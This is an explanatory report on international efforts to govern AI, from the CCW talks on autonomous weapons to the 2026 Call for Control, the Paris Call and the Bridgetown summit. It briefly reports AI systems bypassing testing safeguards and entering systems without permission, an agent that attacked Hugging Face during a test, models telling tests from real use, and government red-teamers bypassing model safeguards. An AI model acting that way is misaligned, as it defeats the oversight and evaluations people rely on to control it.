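The convention that produced the laser ban has also hosted the longest-running talks between states about AI. Since May 2014 its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 they again put off deciding whether to negotiate a treaty.

### A rule that lets one state object

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, and each state chooses which protocols to join. The most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes this practice as a de facto veto that tends to produce weak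 agreements or none.

The talks began as informal meetings. A Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The five-yearly review conference in December 2021 could have opened treaty negotiations. According to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021), states agreed only to continue their discussions.

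In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for states to finish a treaty by 2026. A month later the parties asked the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report in 2026. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, criticized this plan for using up all the time available without negotiating anything. The experts met for ten days a year. The parties' annual meeting in 2025, held in a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

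### What counts as autonomous

States have argued from the start about how to define autonomous weapons, because the definition determines which weapons a treaty would affect. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition, under which a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could learn to do things its users did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting a ban on it. The US Defense Department uses a much broader definition that covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own. That includes equipment already in service, and the United States has opposed new prohibitions.

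By December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally defined such a system as a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (*Rolling text*, 2025). The definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) requires only that the weapon selects targets and applies force to them.

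The experts' wording adds the verb "identify", which could matter. Suppose an operator sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain wood. The drone selects the particular tank, so it is an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross definition. But a government could argue that the experts' wording does not cover the drone, because the operator had already identified the target as "tanks in this wood".

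### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states support a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The ICRC's 2021 proposal would ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and weapons designed to attack people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and would require people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene.

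The United States and several allies proposed a similar two-tier structure in 2023, but their first tier would prohibit much less. It would ban weapons that cannot be used in accordance with the law of war, which are already illegal. Support for "two tiers" is therefore weak evidence that a state would give up any weapon it wants.

Russia opposes any new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no convincing case for them, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India has argued that a binding treaty is premature and that the subject belongs in the CCW, where India can block a treaty. China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous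 weapons but not on developing them, and in September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" next step.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have led the states that want a binding protocol. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that more than 70 were ready a year later.

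The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, requires "control and human judgement", and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and basic changes at the last minute. The ICRC had considered the draft at the start of the final week strong enough for treaty negotiations, but wanted several additions.

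### What armies did in the meantime

| Date | The talks | Reported use in war | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Informal meetings begin | Warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically | Well documented, but the guns are defensive and crews supervise them |
| March 2020 | States have endorsed 11 principles | Drones in Libya may have attacked retreating soldiers without an operator | UN investigators wrote in 2021 that the drones were programmed to do so, but did not show that one had killed anybody this way |
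| October 2023 | One month before the experts' new mandate | A Ukrainian company says its drones have attacked without an operator on a small scale | The manufacturer's own claim |
| 2024–2025 | Experts revise their draft | Drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch to a target | Many reports, but an operator usually picks the target |
| June 2025 | Experts revise their draft | Ukrainian military intelligence says a Russian drone, the V2U, can find and select targets itself | An enemy's analysis, which concerns what the drone can do more than how Russia used it |

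The evidence is strongest for partial autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio link between drone and operator, often in the last few hundred metres. A drone that follows a chosen vehicle by camera can still hit it after losing contact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Her figures come from people involved in the Ukrainian programme, not from a controlled comparison, but they help explain why armies want the technology.

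Full autonomy is much harder to prove. The same drone may fly with or without an operator's approval, and its wreckage seldom shows which. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and governments have a reason to accuse the enemy of using autonomous weapons. AI that recommends targets to a human, as the United States and Israel have reportedly used in the Middle East, is not fully autonomous, although a person who approves a target within seconds may exercise little judgement.

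Even the organisations that want a treaty have been inconsistent about the current state of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's August paper calls them "already a reality". In the same month, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president warned that a race towards greater autonomy was well under way, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But Swissinfo reported that the two organisations could not confirm at a press conference in Geneva that such weapons had ever been used.

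Part of the inconsistency probably comes from the definition of an autonomous weapon. If automatic naval guns count, deployment began decades before the talks, but if only a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own counts, nobody has publicly proved that deployment has happened. Either way, autonomy became more useful to armies while diplomats were discussing it, and the war in Ukraine gave armies a reason to keep it that hardly existed in 2014.

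### Votes in New York and a decision in Geneva

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and in which every member state can vote, has backed a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collect states' views in a UN report | 164 | 5, including Russia and India | 8 |
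| 2024 | Hold consultations in New York | 161 | 3, including Russia | 13 |
| 2025 | Finish the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5, including Russia and the United States | 8 |
| 2026 | "Advance to negotiations" in the CCW | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States | 9 |

The full General Assembly adopted the first of these resolutions in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Later resolutions made stronger requests, and support stayed high. The United States changed its position the most, voting for the 2023 resolution and against the last two. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for "an instrument" without wanting a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument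 or were open to negotiating one.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The seven leading treaty supporters had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had suggested 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028. On the first day, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

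The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The United States also opposed a treaty mandate and favoured voluntary norms. The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend making it either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties must decide.

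The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts made some progress by moving from drafting "elements" to drafting an "instrument", but any state can still block the text, its legal form or both. If the parties adopted a protocol at the end of 2028 and it took as long to enter into force as the laser ban did, it would bind its first members in the second half of 2031.

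### Summits where nobody has a veto

The separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) help show how much the consensus rule matters. They cover all military uses of AI and produce non-binding texts. A state that dislikes a text can decline to endorse it, and the others go ahead.

About 60 states endorsed the first text, in The Hague in February 2023, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. India endorsed neither. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and the United States and China were not among them.

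The need for consensus can't explain those refusals, since the text was not legally binding and no state could block it. The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other directly, and Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026.

### Whether consensus is to blame

Supporters of a treaty have good evidence that the CCW's consensus rule causes delay. Most states voted for negotiations in October, and three weeks later a few states stopped them. Iran, North Korea and Syria likewise blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013. Other governments took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3.

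But the laser ban passed under the same rule as soon as the United States agreed to it. The rule allows a major power's objection to block an agreement, but it is not why major powers object. Russia has opposed new law throughout, and the United States resisted a binding treaty even while voting for the Assembly's resolutions.

The 98 states could negotiate without the major military powers. Stop Killer Robots favours the General Assembly, where no single government can block the discussion, but many treaty supporters have stayed in the CCW because the major powers are there. The CCW's consensus rule has therefore prevented a treaty even among willing states. Such a treaty would still leave out much of the world's most advanced weaponry, because the major powers have their own interests in not joining.

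When a power blocks a protocol it could decline to join, one likely reason is that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even for states that don't join. The landmine treaty gives some idea of how strong that effect is.

### What leaving achieved for landmines

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments wrote the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. That December, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

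The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members report on their own mines each year and can request a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing mines fell from more than 50 to about 12 by 2024. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. American forces almost stopped using these mines after 1991, but that change began before the treaty, so the treaty is only partly responsible for it. Russia has laid them in very large numbers in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with some.

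The Ottawa mine ban shows that states can leave a consensus forum and finish a treaty quickly. It is also evidence against a strict version of the sequencing problem, although mines had become less important to most of the armies that gave them up, and mine victims were easy to show to the public. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are becoming more useful, and investigators often can't tell whether a machine chose the victim.

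The treaty banning anti-personnel mines held less well where members feared a rival that had not joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026. Withdrawal took six months' notice, but they had destroyed their stocks of mines and needed time to rebuild them. A government leaving a ban on autonomous weapons might need much less time, because it could keep its remotely piloted drones during the ban and then change their software.

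## AI summits, testing institutes and the 2026 joint declarations

Governments have relied mostly on declarations since they began meeting about the most capable AI systems in 2023. A state can simply ignore a declaration, whereas leaving a treaty usually requires notice. Governments signed non-binding texts at four large summits and also asked companies to make promises. Signing required little, so what governments and companies did afterwards is better evidence of their commitment.

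### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. FOX 35 Orlando's *Multi-nation agreement seeks cooperation on development of 'frontier' AI tech* reported that twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. The European Union also signed. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that frontier AI could create substantial risks through deliberate misuse or a failure of control. The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities but requires nothing of them.

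China's signature was probably the main achievement. Its vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that AI should always remain under human control, Courthouse News reported. He added that every country, whatever its size, has a right to use AI.

On the second day, a smaller group without China went further, with several governments and leading AI companies agreeing that governments should help test new models before and after release. Five months after the summit, most of the companies had not kept the promise. Politico reported the following April that, among the big developers, only Google DeepMind had given the new British testing institute anything close to early access. Access improved later.

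The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific about the dangers. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China attended but did not sign. The signatories agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also planned to set thresholds at which such risks become severe, in time for the next summit.

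The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to jobs, public services and energy. Norway, for example, joined a coalition there for AI that uses less energy (Norwegian government, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the main declaration.

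The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A stronger text might have won over the British but would have pushed the Americans further away.

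India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, endorsed its declaration, which is entirely voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so it evidently did not regard endorsing the declaration as a step towards it. AI companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to test their models in more languages. These measures would be useful, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

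| Summit | Main subject of the text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Severe risks and thresholds for them | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

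The number of signatories roughly tripled between the first summit and the fourth, while what they agreed to do about dangerous models shrank. This partly reflects a real disagreement about priorities. A government with no frontier developer and few data centres may see being left out of AI as a bigger risk than losing control of it. But agreeing on thresholds, the one task that would have led towards limits, disappeared from the agenda after Seoul.

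### What became of the companies' promises

In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, defining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk low enough.

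By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Voluntary promises are often kept less well than this, and anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

The promise to stop is much harder to assess. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, so it can keep the commitment by moving a threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in spring 2026, but this doesn't show that it did so because of the Seoul commitments.

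Companies have also loosened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Companies face the same problem as rival states, because voluntary promises don't assure any of them that the others will hold back.

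### Shared evidence and common reporting

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well known safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report makes no policy recommendations, which has helped governments with very different policies to support it. The UN's scientific panel now does similar work with a mandate from the General Assembly.

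The first International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments that is essentially the Collingridge dilemma. The second edition reported that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The report was still published, but the refusal weakened the claim that all the main AI powers start from the same facts.

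In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued an 11-point voluntary code for AI developers under the name Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code. About 20 organisations reported in the first round. They all answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare the answers, but nobody audits them.

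The OECD has had more influence through its definitions. It adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them the same year. The European Union later based its AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Shared definitions are a modest achievement, but states can lose a lot of time without them, as they have in the talks on autonomous weapons.

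### How the institutes test models

Without their own specialists, governments have to rely on what companies publish. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders endorsed a plan for such institutes to work together. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the EU, and China has never belonged to it.

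The members run joint tests, mainly to see whether different laboratories get the same result from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes first did this with Meta's Llama 3.1, testing its general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up. A second exercise covered two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers checked whether the models would help with crime, reveal private information or yield to attempts to bypass their safeguards. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic grading made mistakes, so people still had to check the results. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which failed safety checks more often than the chat models had.

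These results are useful for anyone who may later write a capability threshold into an agreement, because small differences in method can change a score. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, and the network has no power to demand an unreleased model.

Governments' access to models before release depends on separate agreements with each company. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major models before and after release. The American institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American testers bypassed Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the cases they tried.

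Such access can lead to repairs. In 2025 the American institute found a way to take control of the computer sessions that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaw within one working day. This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a company has missed, but weaker evidence about what happens when a fix would be expensive or a delay would help a competitor, because neither institute could have ordered OpenAI to wait.

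The institutes' names and purposes changed during 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In December the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

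The institutes kept testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so the name changes should not be given too much weight. Removing the word "safety" may also have made it easier for the United States to stay. The American institute's new purpose matters more, because it is supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules, which makes it an awkward partner in building the common tests those rules would depend on.

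Some governments have added arrangements between pairs of institutes. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada agreed to exchange information about frontier models and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries can share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This may solve part of the secrecy problem, but only among close allies, for whom the problem was already smallest.

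The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed in November, provides for similar exchanges with AI Norway and creates no legal obligations. It also sets out plans for the two countries' defence AI units to work more closely on developing and adopting military systems. Even governments that lead the calls for control of AI are therefore increasing their own reliance on it.

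### The Call for Control

By September 2026 several governments had decided not to wait for Washington and Beijing. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. Three days later the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the UN General Assembly in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the one-page text of the appeal, cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, and makes three requests.

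Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

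The text is more ambitious than any of the summit declarations because it mentions both thresholds and verification, but it is cautious in places. It calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing, although only a government can force an unwilling company to test. The signatories commit only to exploring the idea of the institution. They don't say who would choose the thresholds or what the states would do once they had convened.

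Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed the appeal at its launch, as did European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government published the appeal a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries by then. The appeal remained open to others.

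The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at that point. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, a Le Monde Informatique article on France's absence, sensibly warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. France and the United Kingdom were preparing their own initiatives. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

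When asked on the radio what an appeal changes, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded that it was a fair question. He answered that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it has, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Stubb said the world could compete, cooperate or slow down, and he preferred cooperation. Støre came closer to asking for a slower pace, saying that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them.

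### Carney's proposed stability body

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the appeal and has separately proposed an international body for technology stability. The natural comparison is the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it in April 2009, after the effects of several large bank collapses had spread across the world. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU.

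The Financial Stability Board is not based on a treaty, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Its members agree on standards, put them into national law and review one another's progress. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. A similar body for AI could identify the most dangerous models or developers and leave enforcement to the governments that have authority over them. It could also revise its standards without waiting for governments to ratify the changes.

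A body modelled on the Financial Stability Board is an attractive design for a technology that changes quickly, but the financial board had advantages that AI lacks. Governments created it in 2009, after a crisis that had already cost their taxpayers heavily. The countries with the largest banks were members from the start, and regulators had long had legal powers over banks. An AI equivalent would depend on national regulators that don't yet exist in many countries, and without the United States and China, its members would be setting standards mainly for foreign companies.

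### The Paris Call

France made its own attempt on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. Unlike the Nordic appeal, the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was signed by companies as well as governments. It contains commitments on three subjects.

Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. The text gives the network of government institutes a supporting role in making results comparable.

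Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The quoted phrase is the most valuable part of the text because the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July was running in a test, and rules that apply only once a product reaches customers would not have covered it. The words "within their control" exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The text acknowledges the danger of *abliteration*, a technique for removing a model's learned refusals, but commits nobody to a remedy.

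The third subject is early warning. The signatories want to classify incidents the same way and share timely information on serious ones among companies and governments. They say they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the text sets no deadline for a warning. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and a company could still argue that a similar delay was timely.

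Early accounts of who signed differ because governments added names after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine the next day, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, but only the Canadian list includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The French and Dutch versions of the declaration call for urgent results on verification, while the Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, does not.

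| Text signed | States |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Call only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

(The table uses the launch list for the Call for Control and the Dutch list of 10 November for the Paris Call.)

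The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. This is in one respect a step back from Seoul, where Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu all made commitments. It is also progress, because two of the leading American developers accepted a text their own government did not sign.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked teeth. The main gap is that the signatories agreed on no shared limits to risk. In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that they would prohibit everywhere. The Paris Call fell well short of that goal. Macron was more favourable, saying that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation,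 incident alerts and the responsibility of developers.

Both descriptions are accurate, but CeSIA's criticism matters more. A shared evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, and a shutdown mechanism can stop it, but without an agreed limit the developer still decides whether the danger is great enough to use the mechanism. Ministers had set out to define such limits in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

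The text also qualifies its stronger promises. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which a company could read as permission to continue as before. But without those qualifications, Anthropic and OpenAI might well have declined to join.

### Bridgetown and the request for a framework within a year

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes the summit's purpose as closing the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to 谭's Chinese-language dispatch *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*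 (2026).

At the summit, António Guterres asked UN member states for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, so that countries could learn from each other. He asked for comparable assessments and common terms, without insisting on a single model for every country. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

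Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people from them. The Medicare breach supports her argument. It took place in a rich country with capable security agencies, yet the government learned of the attack from the company responsible. A small state with no testing institute would depend even more on what developers chose to tell it.

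In its Call to Action, the summit urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of compute. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Nordic appeal. Mottley reported support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

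A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Even the Montreal Protocol took nine months, and it built on an existing framework convention. A non-binding framework would be quicker, but governments had already produced several by November 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, who did not make the request, will have to pursue it.

### What a coalition can do without the main developers

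Twenty-four countries signed at least one of the autumn's two declarations. Few of them have a developer close to the frontier. None can order OpenAI, Google or Alibaba to stop training a model, but they have other kinds of influence.

Access to customers is the most practical. The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. The code gives a developer five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so a similar rule in Australia would have required it to report the incident by 17 August at the latest,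 more than three weeks before it did.

If Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and others adopted the same duties, a developer would find it costly to avoid them all, and one set of tests could satisfy every regulator. This would turn parts of both declarations into law without the consent of Washington or Beijing. But a developer can withdraw a product, as American technology companies have sometimes done in Europe, and a government whose hospitals and ministries already depend on a model may be reluctant to enforce the duties. Market rules also have less effect on a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories in another country.

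Some members have influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. These governments could in principle make exports conditional on safety rules, though neither declaration mentions the idea. It would be difficult in practice, because ASML's machines contain important American parts and the United States has pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales to China. A threat against American chip supplies would also invite retaliation from an ally that both countries rely on for defence.

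The coalition's testing capacity is easier to use. The British institute already works with leading companies, and governments without an institute could use its findings. This requires companies to keep granting access, so it works best if customers in several large markets come to expect an independent evaluation before they buy.

The coalition can also prepare rules that larger powers might accept later. When talks on landmines stalled, Canada and its partners had a treaty text ready within a year, and the treaty had some influence even on states that didn't join. The comparison is limited because each country that gave up landmines directly reduced the danger, whereas the number of frontier models would hardly change if 24 countries stopped training them.

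The British presidency of the G20 will therefore matter more than the number of signatories on either list. The G20 includes the United States, China, the European Union and most of the large economies in the coalition, and Guterres's one-year deadline falls within the British term. Because the G20 decides by consensus, the United Kingdom will need terms that both the United States and China can accept.

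## The United Nations panel, dialogue and Security Council debate

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states, most of which have no seat of their own in the G20. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on how to govern the technology. Neither can make rules, but UN members have already split over a resolution about them, and the United States objects to both.

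### How the two bodies came about

The idea came from an advisory body that António Guterres had appointed. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the seven institutions the report proposed, including a global fund, an exchange for technical standards and an AI office inside the UN. A scientific panel and a policy dialogue required less of governments than a fund would have. In September 2024, governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital policy.

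Working out the details took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. The United States could have requested a vote, as it did the same day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, when it cast the only vote against, according to the UN's account of the meeting.

Supporters of the new bodies wanted different things from them. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, stressed help with building AI skills and a real part in making the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups.

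The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to summarise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, it presents the report to the Dialogue and gives updates on its work up to twice a year. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss cooperation and compare what has worked, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*.

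The panel's mandate is to review existing research, so it has no right to test an unreleased model or question a company's staff. The UN's July 2025 draft of the resolution also excluded military uses of AI from the work of both the panel and the dialogue. That boundary is awkward because a model that can find security holes for a software company can also find them for an army.

### The scientific panel

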